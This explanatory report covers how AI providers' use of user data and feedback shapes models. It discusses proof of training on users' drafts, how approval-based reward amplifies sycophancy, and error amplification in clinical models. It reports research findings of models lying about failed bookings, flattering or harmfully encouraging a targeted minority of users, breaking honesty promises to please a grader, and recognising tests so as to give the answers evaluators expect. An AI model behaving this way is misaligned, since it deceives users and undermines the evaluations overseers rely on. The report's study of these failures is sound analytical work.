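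Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, *The New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). If both statements are true, they rule out training on the transcripts and the biology team reading them. Anthropic's terms can't confirm the statement about training, because since August 2025 they have allowed the company to train on consumer chats unless the user declines. The best test of Mestre's explanation would be the instructions Anthropic's staff gave the agents, and dated records from Copenhagen would show what the team there had shared by then.

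### Why membership inference is weak proof

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. In a simple version, an examiner measures the probability the model assigns to the text and classifies it as a training text if that probability exceeds a threshold. Some texts the model never trained on will also exceed the threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of these untrained texts that do, so if 10 out of 1,000 exceed it, the rate is 1%.

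That figure is meaningful only if the model certainly did not train on the 1,000 comparison texts and they otherwise resemble the suspect one. Texts written after the training data cutoff meet the first condition but often fail the second, because topics and vocabulary change. The test may then be detecting only a text's age. Du and colleagues report that early studies had this flaw, and that under stricter conditions the tests did no better than random guessing on data from a model's initial training. A positive result would then leave the odds above unchanged.

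Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts would be especially hard to test. They build on published papers that may well be in a model's training data, so some of their notation and phrasing would be predictable even if the model had never trained on the drafts. AI models also wrote much of the text, and Buckmaster describes some of the write-ups as much closer to what models produce than to a paper by a person. A new OpenAI model might predict an older OpenAI model's prose very well without having trained on it. A fair comparison would need other unpublished drafts on the same subject, also written with AI, that OpenAI had certainly never trained on. An examiner would need about 300 such drafts, with no false positives among them, to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%.

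Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das, Gautam Kamath and Florian Tramèr raised a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). They argued that a test cannot prove a model trained on a text unless we know how likely the test would be to flag that text as training data if the model had not trained on it. Measuring that directly would mean retraining the model without the text, which an outsider cannot do with a commercial model.

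Newer tests are more sensitive. Du and colleagues describe some that combine weak signals from many sentences in a document, and others that involve training hundreds of comparison models. Tests also work much better on fine-tuned models, and developers often use conversations for fine-tuning. But greater sensitivity does not fix a bad comparison. If each of a hundred sentences is slightly too predictable for a reason unrelated to training, combining them produces strong but false evidence that the model was trained on the document.

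A long passage that the model reproduces word for word is much better evidence, because chance cannot plausibly explain it. The examiner still has to check that the passage did not come from the prompt. Cooper gives the extreme example of giving a chatbot the first sentence of Harry Potter and telling it to repeat it, which shows only that it can follow instructions. The examiner also has to test the right model. Buckmaster and Alpöge published their Euler proof on 7 September, so any model trained on web pages from after that date might have learned it from the public version. Only OpenAI has that week's version of the model that solved Navier–Stokes.

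### Canaries planted beforehand

A canary avoids the problem of finding comparison texts, because the user creates them in advance. Before pasting in a draft, the user lists, say, 10,000 equally plausible strings, such as invented file numbers, picks one at random for the draft and keeps the others private. Later, an examiner ranks all 10,000 by the model's probabilities, as in an exposure test. If the provider never trained on the draft, the chosen string is equally likely to land at any rank:

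P(rank is k or better | not trained) = k / 10,000

A place in the top ten would therefore happen by chance only 0.1% of the time. This figure holds for any model, provided the choice was truly random and the list stayed private.

A model may train on a canary and still barely retain it. In experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, codes that appeared once had a median rank of about 1,160 out of 20,000. A model that had not trained on the code would rank it at least that high 5.8% of the time, which is too often to support an accusation. Several canaries give a stronger test. If a user plants ten, each chosen independently from its own list, a model that had not trained on them would rank all ten in the top half of their lists only once in 1,024 times.

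The test also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each string, which ordinary chat products do not show. A negative result is weak evidence that the model was not trained on the conversation. Before training, a privacy filter might remove a canary that looks like an odd file number, or a developer might drop it when rewriting the conversation. The canary is also less likely to leave a trace if it appears only in the user's message and the developer trains only on replies.

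A positive canary result would show that the provider trained on the marked text or a copy of it, but not that the model's later theorem came from that text. The canary must be in place before the dispute starts, and Buckmaster's statement does not mention one.

### Training records and who holds them

The most direct evidence is a data-lineage record, which traces each training example to its source and lists the datasets used to train each version of a model. The date training began is much less useful. OpenAI started training its new model 13 days after the pair's breakthrough, when the drafts already existed, but it may have closed the dataset long before then. It also switched its agents to a further-trained version during the effort. An examiner would therefore need the closing date of every dataset used up to the version that found the proof.

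Once a provider has de-identified a conversation by separating it from the user's account, it can no longer look up everything that came from that user. This may be why OpenAI at first said it could not rule out an indirect contribution. OpenAI could still search the training data for distinctive sentences or formulas from the drafts. That search would find copied text but could miss a synthetic example that expressed the same idea in other words, or a reward model that had learned from the pair's reactions.

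| Evidence | What it could establish | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Account type and training settings | Whether the terms allowed training | User and provider |
| Dated drafts and conversations | What the provider had received, and when | User and provider |
| Dataset closing dates and lineage records | Whether the work entered the training data | Provider |
| Records of staff access | Whether employees opened the conversation | Provider |
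| Prompts and agents' logs | Whether the work or a hint was in the context window | Provider |
| Messages about the rumour | What staff had heard before they started | Provider's staff and their informants |
| Canary | Whether the model trained on the marked text | User has the list; provider has the probabilities |

The provider holds most of this evidence, including almost everything that could clear it. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used. Those could help show whether the model was given hints or had the pair's text in its context window, but not whether it was trained on their work. TNW also raises the questions of which products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI will release its agents' logs. According to Live Science, Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation into how OpenAI's work began.

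A lawsuit can force a provider to open its records, but searching them is slow. Lawyers for *The New York Times* and other newspapers that sued OpenAI for copyright infringement spent over 150 hours searching its training data for the newspapers' articles, according to The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI's engineers then accidentally erased some of what the lawyers had found. The newspapers were searching for published articles, but a scientist who wants an outside examiner to search for an unpublished idea first has to show the examiner the idea, and needs a confidentiality agreement or a protective order to do so safely.

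## How user approval pushes models toward pleasing answers

Even if a later model retains nothing of the lawyer's memo, training it on users' approval can make it more sycophantic if users tend to approve of answers they enjoy hearing. A sycophantic model favours what the user wants to hear over what is accurate or sound.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if it validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that called for correction, qualification or resistance. Telling a lawyer that a strong case is strong is therefore not sycophantic, because the answer is correct.

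### Politeness, personalisation and deference

Politeness is about how a model delivers an answer, and a polite answer can still be unwelcome, as in "I can see why your client feels wronged, but the deadline for suing passed in March." Personalisation fits an answer to the user, for example by citing Colorado cases to a Colorado lawyer or leaving out the basics for a cardiologist. Personalisation becomes sycophancy when the user's hopes change the model's conclusion.

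Deference to an expert is harder to distinguish from sycophancy. A surgeon who reports what a scan showed gives the model evidence it lacks, and the model should normally accept it. If the surgeon says only that a dose is safe, that opinion counts as some evidence but should not outweigh a well-documented maximum dose. A model that changes its answer after an expert objects may therefore be responding sensibly. Many experiments avoid this ambiguity by having the supposed expert assert something the researchers know is false.

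Whether an answer is sycophantic also depends on what the user asked for. If a litigator asks for the best argument for one side, a one-sided answer isn't sycophantic, provided the model doesn't invent precedents. A litigator who asks for the odds of winning wants an estimate, and a one-sided answer would be sycophantic even if every sentence in it were true. The question "Our case is strong, isn't it?" invites agreement, but a lawyer who is deciding whether to settle needs an estimate of the odds, so a good answer would include one.

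One way to detect sycophancy is to change the outcome the user wants while keeping the evidence the same. Suppose a model gives the claimant a 70% chance of winning when the claimant's lawyer pastes in a case file, and gives the defendant a 70% chance when the defendant's lawyer pastes in the same file. The two estimates add up to 140%, so at least one is too high. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) applies this idea by comparing how much a model agrees with a claim when the prompt's wording favours the claim and when it favours the opposite.

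### How a small gap in approval grows

Developers who train a model on feedback usually want two things. They want high reward, and they want the new model to stay close to the old one so that it doesn't lose other abilities. For each prompt, training therefore tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, old model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_new / p_old) over the new model's answers. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The developer chooses β, and a smaller β lets the new model move further from the old one.

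At the optimum, r(y) − β log(p_new(y) / p_old(y)) has the same value for every answer y, where r(y) is the answer's reward. If one answer had a higher value than another, moving a little probability to it would improve the total. Rearranging gives

p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, base their analysis on the same formula, although their β is the inverse of this one.

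Suppose many lawyers ask a model about similar weak cases. The model gives the correct but unwelcome answer 80% of the time and an agreeable wrong answer 20% of the time. Of the lawyers who receive the correct answer, 60% approve of it, compared with 75% for the wrong answer. If the reward is the approval rate and β is 0.1, one round of training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp((0.75 − 0.60) / 0.1), or about 4.48. If each later round starts from the latest model, it multiplies the odds by the same factor again.

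| Rounds of training | Odds of the wrong answer | Probability of the wrong answer | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% | 63% |
| 1 | 1.12 | 53% | 68% |
| 2 | 5.02 | 83% | 73% |
| 3 | 22.5 | 96% | 74% |

Most lawyers approved of the correct answer throughout, yet the model almost stopped giving it. A provider that watched only the approval rate would think the model was improving in every round.

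### What the calculation assumes

The result depends heavily on which model the penalty measures distance from. If every round used the original model, the wrong answer would stay at 53% however many rounds the provider ran. Three rounds that each use the latest model have the same effect as one round that uses the original with β at a third of its value.

A stronger penalty slows the drift. With β at 0.5, the wrong answer reaches only 25% after one round and 38% after three. The calculation assumes that training finds the exact optimum and there are only two possible answers. Neither holds in real training, which changes a model's general habits as well as its answer to one question.

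Approval stays constant in the example, but people may learn from bad advice. If enough lawyers lost cases that the model had called strong, approval of encouraging answers might fall below 60%, and training would then make those answers less common. The example also treats approval as reliable, although some users accept drafts with errors in them and others may deliberately cast misleading votes.

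Approval is rarely the only reward. If the developer adds a bonus of 0.10 for correct answers, the wrong answer's share rises to 29% after one round instead of 53%. With a bonus of 0.20, it falls to 13%. A bonus of 0.15, equal to the gap in approval, leaves the share unchanged.

Shapira and colleagues show that the shift depends on how divided the old model is between agreeing with the user and correcting them. A model that almost never gives the wrong answer changes little at first. If it gives the wrong answer 0.1% of the time, one round of retraining raises that to only 0.4%. But this protection weakens with repeated rounds, and after three the rate has reached 8%.

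Average approval doesn't always predict the direction of the drift, because exp(r/β) gives extra weight to unusually high rewards. Suppose 95% of agreeable answers have an approval rate of 0.50, while the other 5% are charming enough that every user approves of them. Agreeable answers then average 0.525, below the correct answer's 0.60. With β at 0.1, training would still raise the share of agreeable answers from 20% to about 43%, and most of those would be the charming ones.

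### What people reward when they compare answers

The approval rates above are invented, but *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided some of the first evidence that people do favour agreeable answers. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs. They used these comparisons to fit a statistical model that predicted which reply the human rater had preferred. No feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

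The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but they scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers made the test severe by choosing each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts.

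Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning with this reward model, but the language model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When the researchers instead generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, two of the three forms they measured decreased.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta recently examined three datasets in much more detail. For each one, they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

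| Dataset | Who compared the replies | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, which weakens the simple explanation that models learn flattery because people reward it. But a model might still learn from many justified agreements to agree in general. The team analysed the ratings without training any models on them, so it could not test this.

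The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral and interpersonal claims is the most worrying for retraining on user feedback, because the voters there are real users. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback is more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since that person may share the mistake in the prompt. A lawyer who gives a thumbs-up is likewise rating an answer to their own prompt. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it, because the datasets also differ in their topics and instructions.

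Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. For each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and decreased it on the others. Training on feedback can therefore make a model more sycophantic on a large minority of questions while making it more honest on the rest, and an average over all of them might hide the increase in sycophancy.

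Whether training pushes a model toward agreement or correction also depends on how strongly people prefer one reply to the other. Suppose raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine comparisons and correction 99% of the time in a tenth. A standard reward model would still tend to favour correction, because it learns from the average log-odds, and the tenth comparison contributes more to that average than the other nine combined.

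### Training on simulated users' thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the full cycle of user feedback and retraining, though with simulated users. They started with Llama 3 8B, an open model with safety training, and had another language model play the users and rate Llama's replies. They trained Llama on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated this until approval stopped rising.

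In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so after training the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. The model learned such behaviour in only a few rounds, even though its earlier safety training had discouraged it.

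The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This result matters most for professional tools, where the users who want reassurance may be a minority. A model could learn to flatter a nervous junior lawyer while remaining candid with the senior partner who decides whether to buy the tool.

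These experiments show what such training can produce, but not how often. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, developed similar problems. The study had no human users, partly because repeatedly releasing such models to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

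### Learning what the grader wants

Besides learning to agree with the user, a model can learn a broader strategy of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs during training, such as a reward model or an automated check. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

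The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Both copies were then given a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If a model ignored its grader, the grader's supposed preference should have made little difference to its behaviour.

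| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the larger change came from the belief that the grader valued honesty. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during the run on average across 14 coding tests, though not equally in every test.

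This experiment didn't measure sycophancy, because the grader rewarded something other than what the user wanted. It is still relevant because a reward-seeking model's honesty would depend on what its grader rewards. If the grader were a reward model trained on lawyers' thumbs-ups, the model would seek reward by predicting what lawyers approve of. If the grader checked facts, the model might instead answer accurately wherever it expected a check.

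### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real-world case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI later wrote that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alongside other changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the worked example, this would be like shrinking the bonus for correct answers until it no longer outweighed the gap in approval. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, states that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

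OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, as one would expect if the fault is that people like the answers too much. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone, and none of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

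The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, to add sycophancy tests, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial that users could opt into.

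OpenAI shipped several changes together before the incident, and each had looked beneficial alone, so the incident does not prove that thumbs-ups make models sycophantic, although it is often cited as proof. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Measuring how much feedback contributed would require training the same model without the extra reward and comparing the two, and neither of OpenAI's posts reports such a comparison.

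The chatbot's memory feature could have contributed to the sycophancy without changing the model's weights. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models by putting a short profile of the user just before a question meant to tempt them into agreeing. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. If a lawyer finds that a chatbot has become more flattering, saved notes may therefore be the cause, and the lawyer could check by asking again with memory turned off.

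### How often models give in to doctors and patients

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of nine models on 1,391 medical cases. A simulated patient described the symptoms, received a ranked list of diagnoses, and then insisted three times on a different, incorrect one without adding any evidence. On average, the models ranked the patient's diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 32.1% when the incorrect diagnosis was plausible.

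Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did best, adopting patients' plausible but wrong diagnoses in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations. Both almost always rejected invented diseases, which Gemma 3 27B, an open model, accepted half the time. But when patients suggested a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to something the patient had not suggested. The models also often changed their diagnoses when patients expressed doubt without naming a disease. Some apparent flattery may therefore be a general readiness to abandon an answer when somebody objects, which is just as dangerous for the patient.

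Models may give more pleasing answers to professional users than to patients. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials on five open models, using 500 medical questions with verified answers. When a user challenged a correct answer with a false claim, the models gave in 5.05% of the time if the user claimed to be a layperson and 9.01% if the user claimed to be a physician. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for claimed physicians. Some extra deference to a physician is reasonable, but here it led the models to abandon correct answers.

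When a user challenged an earlier answer and cited several invented sources, the models gave in 5.67% of the time, compared with 8.69% when the user cited nothing. The models' written reasoning suggests that they examined the evidence more closely in this situation. When the same false claim appeared in the user's first message, fake sources made the models more likely to accept it.

### When the client's story becomes the legal analysis

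Legal sycophancy is harder to measure because legal questions often lack a single correct answer. An early study, *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), avoided this problem by asking models about events that never happened, such as a dissent by a judge who had not dissented. The models tended to answer as if the false premise were true.

More recent tests found large differences between models. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions accompanied by a confident false claim from a supposed expert. GPT-5 chose the expert's wrong answer 4% of the time, and the much older GPT-4 80% of the time. International law was among the subjects in which models were easiest to mislead.

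*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) compared law with medicine. As the researchers added more misleading material from seemingly authoritative sources, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 50.5% on medical questions and from 35.7% to 14.8% on legal ones. The models lost nearly three fifths of their correct legal answers and less than a quarter of their medical ones. Their much lower starting accuracy in law may partly explain the difference, since people are also easier to mislead when they are unsure of an answer.

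Larger models did worse in that study, whereas *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that more capable models were less likely to reverse their position. Reversal rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for a small Mistral model. The two results may be compatible, because trusting an official-looking document is a different weakness from giving in to a user. For example, a model could trust an opponent's confident but misleading brief even if the lawyer who pasted it in had no preferred answer.

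None of these tests closely resembles a lawyer asking whether a case is strong. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came closer. Twenty-five legal experts turned 461 real Chinese and American cases into pairs of accounts, one giving the client's beliefs and the other the court's findings. A model interviewed a simulated client who knew only the first account, then wrote a legal memo. A panel of other models graded the memo against both accounts. The best of 26 models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning.

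In a case about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the relevant facts and made no unsupported claims, but scored 0.10 for how well its memo reconciled those facts with the court's findings. It had adopted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first checking whether the client was entitled to the bonus. A lawyer reading such a memo would find it thorough and well supported. The benchmark doesn't measure sycophancy separately, and some low scores reflect questions the model failed to ask, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.562 doesn't mean it flattered the client in the remaining cases.

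Newer models are clearly better at resisting false factual claims, but it is less clear that they give more balanced advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Astra. On average, each model gave people more considerations supporting their decisions than opposing them, and there was no trend over time. More support isn't always a fault, since some decisions are good, but it is unlikely that every model happened to be discussing good decisions.

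A further experiment suggests that models sometimes reach an unwelcome conclusion but don't tell the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first judged each case independently, then replied to the person who wrote the post. Claude shifted least, but it still cleared the writer in 27.7% of the cases where it had independently found them at fault.

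### Rewards that don't depend on pleasing the user

The most direct remedy is to reward accuracy separately. Sharma and colleagues estimated how much this could help by comparing Claude 2's reward model with an ideal one that always ranked truthful replies above sycophantic ones. They had a deliberately sycophantic model generate 4,096 replies to each misconception, then used each reward model to select the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time with Claude 2's reward model and about 25% with the ideal one. In the remaining 25% of cases, presumably none of the 4,096 replies was truthful.

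Shapira and colleagues propose a smaller correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false premise. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.15 would keep the wrong answer at 20%. They prove that no smaller change to the trained model would prevent training from increasing sycophancy. However, the penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had, and they haven't trained a model with it. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when researchers used it to choose between replies.

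Both methods require somebody to know when the user is wrong. Software can check whether code runs or a cited case exists, but not whether the lawyer will win. The penalty also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

Developers could also replace users' ratings with those of an AI judge, but the judge's instructions may also reward pleasing answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set of rules rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on rules for 20 values they had picked as likely to cause trouble. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the rules emphasised the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The difference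 was small but appeared for all 20 values, whereas with randomly chosen values it went in both directions.

Another option is to have an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues found that this often helped but sometimes made the problem subtler. In the booking experiment, the model stopped lying about successful bookings after filtering but learned to steer users away from booking instead. Mixing in standard safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

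### Testing before release and waiting for results

A dedicated sycophancy test might have stopped the GPT-4o update, which flattered people so openly that users noticed within days. Such a test would be less effective against selective flattery. In the study by Williams and colleagues, models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests after harmful training, and those trained to flatter only 2% of users scored the same as before. Extra safety training improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour.

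Providers can test for selective flattery more effectively than outsiders because they have the training conversations, where it is most likely to show up. A provider that trains on lawyers' feedback could take real requests for a forecast, change which side the lawyer represents, and measure how far the forecast moves. It would need many different questions, since Ping and colleagues found that sycophancy varied more between medical questions than between models. It would also have to disguise the test, because models sometimes recognise one and choose the answer they expect the evaluator to want, as Højmark and colleagues observed in GPT-5.5.

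After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help when people soon discover that an answer was bad, but OpenAI's two posts offer no evidence that the change reduces sycophancy. Users can also stay satisfied because a model is sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training became too unstable to show whether using longer conversations reduces manipulation or makes it worse.

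Actual outcomes would be a better signal than satisfaction. A provider could collect the cases in which its model gave a 70% chance of winning and check whether the clients won about 70% of them. This would reveal a general bias towards encouragement, even though no single verdict can show that a forecast was wrong. The sample would leave out settled cases, which probably differ from those that reached a judge.

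Users can reduce sycophancy without waiting for a new model. Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling six models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Sycophancy fell close to zero when the models had to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and they still responded to genuine evidence. A lawyer can do something similar by starting a fresh conversation with memory turned off and asking for the odds from the opponent's side, without revealing which side the lawyer represents.

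## When feedback records accepted errors or planted votes

Even when nobody wants to be flattered, feedback can mislead a developer by recording undeserved approval in the training data. A tired doctor may sign a note without noticing a mistake in it, and someone with an interest in what a model says may vote dishonestly.

### How an overlooked error becomes a label

A label, the answer that training treats as correct, is contaminated if an earlier model's output shaped it. Suppose a model drafts a lease that gives the tenant 14 days to object to a rent increase, although the law requires 30. The lawyer checks the names and the rent, misses the error and sends the lease out. The provider's logs would look the same if the lawyer had checked the law and agreed with the draft. If the provider fine-tunes its next model on final versions, that model becomes more likely to write "14 days" in similar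 leases.

Contamination does not always make a model worse, because review also removes errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians found invented statements in 11.5% of the 356 AI-drafted notes they assessed. If doctors caught 70% of such errors, about 3.5% of signed notes would still contain one. A model that produced invented statements at that lower rate would be better than the one that drafted the notes.

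Retraining a model on lawyers' final versions can make an error more probable if the model always writes its most probable answer. Suppose the correct answer is "30 days", but the model gives it a probability of 40% and gives "14 days" 60%. It then writes "14 days" in every draft. If lawyers catch 30% of these errors, 70% of the final versions are wrong, and a new model that matches them gives "14 days" a probability of 70%. If the old model had chosen each answer in proportion to its probability, only 60% of drafts and 42% of final versions would have been wrong.

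| Share of errors lawyers catch | New probability of "14 days" if the old model always wrote its likeliest answer | New probability if it chose in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 54% |
| 30% | 70% | 42% |
| 60% | 40% | 24% |

A model that always writes its most likely answer will therefore keep making this mistake unless lawyers catch more than half of the errors. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports a similar pattern in experiments on images and language. Models that behaved more as if they were sampling were often better calibrated (their probabilities matched the data more closely), and retraining amplified their biases less.

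The paper also derives a limit on that amplification. If a trained model adds at most δ to the bias in its data, and each round brings m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, the total increase in bias is at most δ(m + k)/m. With one human label for every nine model labels, the limit is 10δ. A draft that a lawyer has skimmed is somewhere between a human label and a model label.

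A provider that rewards drafts for surviving unedited can end up favouring wrong drafts over correct ones. Suppose lawyers correct 30% of wrong drafts but also change 40% of correct ones to fit the firm's house style. Wrong drafts then survive 70% of the time and correct ones 60%. This is a realistic concern in medicine, because *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that doctors' reasons for editing included billing and legal scrutiny as well as accuracy.

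The provider may not notice any of this if it tests the new model on the same kind of signed documents. The test would count "14 days" as correct, so the score would rise as the model repeated the mistake more often.

### Clinical models that learn from their own mistakes

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this process with a model that predicts whether intensive care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts death and the doctors believe it, they may give the patient only palliative care. The patient then dies, and the hospital's records show a correct prediction.

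The researchers used 31,269 records from a Boston hospital, where about 10% of the patients died. In one experiment, the model initially gave a false alarm for 20% of survivors. At those rates, among 1,000 patients, 100 would die anyway and the model would wrongly flag 180 of the 900 who would otherwise survive. If doctors followed every prediction and all 180 died, the records would show 280 deaths, 64% of them caused by the model's mistakes.

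As the researchers updated the model on such records, its false alarms became steadily more common, but its AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed about the same. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem. In another experiment, a model updated every year did clearly better than one trained on the first two years of data and never updated, but when the feedback loop was present, the model that was never updated did better.

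Adam and colleagues first simulated doctors who always believed the model, which they call a worst case. False alarms increased more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement.

In a second study, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, named the problem and examined what makes it worse. Error amplification is the deterioration of a model that its developers update with data corrupted by its own mistakes. They write the recorded label ŷ as follows:

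ŷ = 1 if the true label is 1, or if the model wrongly predicts 1 and the error takes hold; otherwise ŷ = 0

Each of the model's errors enters the records with probability p. Most of the experiments set p to 1, as if the model made every decision by itself. The researchers also compared two models that put the same number of errors into the records. One made false alarms for 20% of survivors, but only a random half of these entered the records. The other used a stricter threshold and made false alarms for 10%, all of which entered the records. The first model deteriorated less. This is encouraging for human review, although real reviewers do not catch errors at random and are more likely to miss plausible ones.

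Corrupted labels were also hard to find afterwards. The team tried three methods for picking out suspicious examples, and none did better than chance on a set of credit-risk data. A label that the model produced matches the model's predictions, so it does not stand out. Discarding every new case that the model had flagged as a likely death, including those it had flagged correctly, was the crudest remedy, but it worked best on the hospital data.

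### When a correct prediction spoils the data

Correct predictions can also damage a model's future training data. If a model warns that a patient will probably die, doctors may treat the patient more intensively and prevent the death. The record then links dangerous symptoms with survival, and a model retrained on it may underestimate the danger.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated retraining on altered outcomes with data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. They trained a model to predict death, changed the recorded outcome for some of the patients it had correctly flagged, and retrained it. They set each model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. When they changed the outcome for 5% of the correctly flagged patients, specificity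 fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining.

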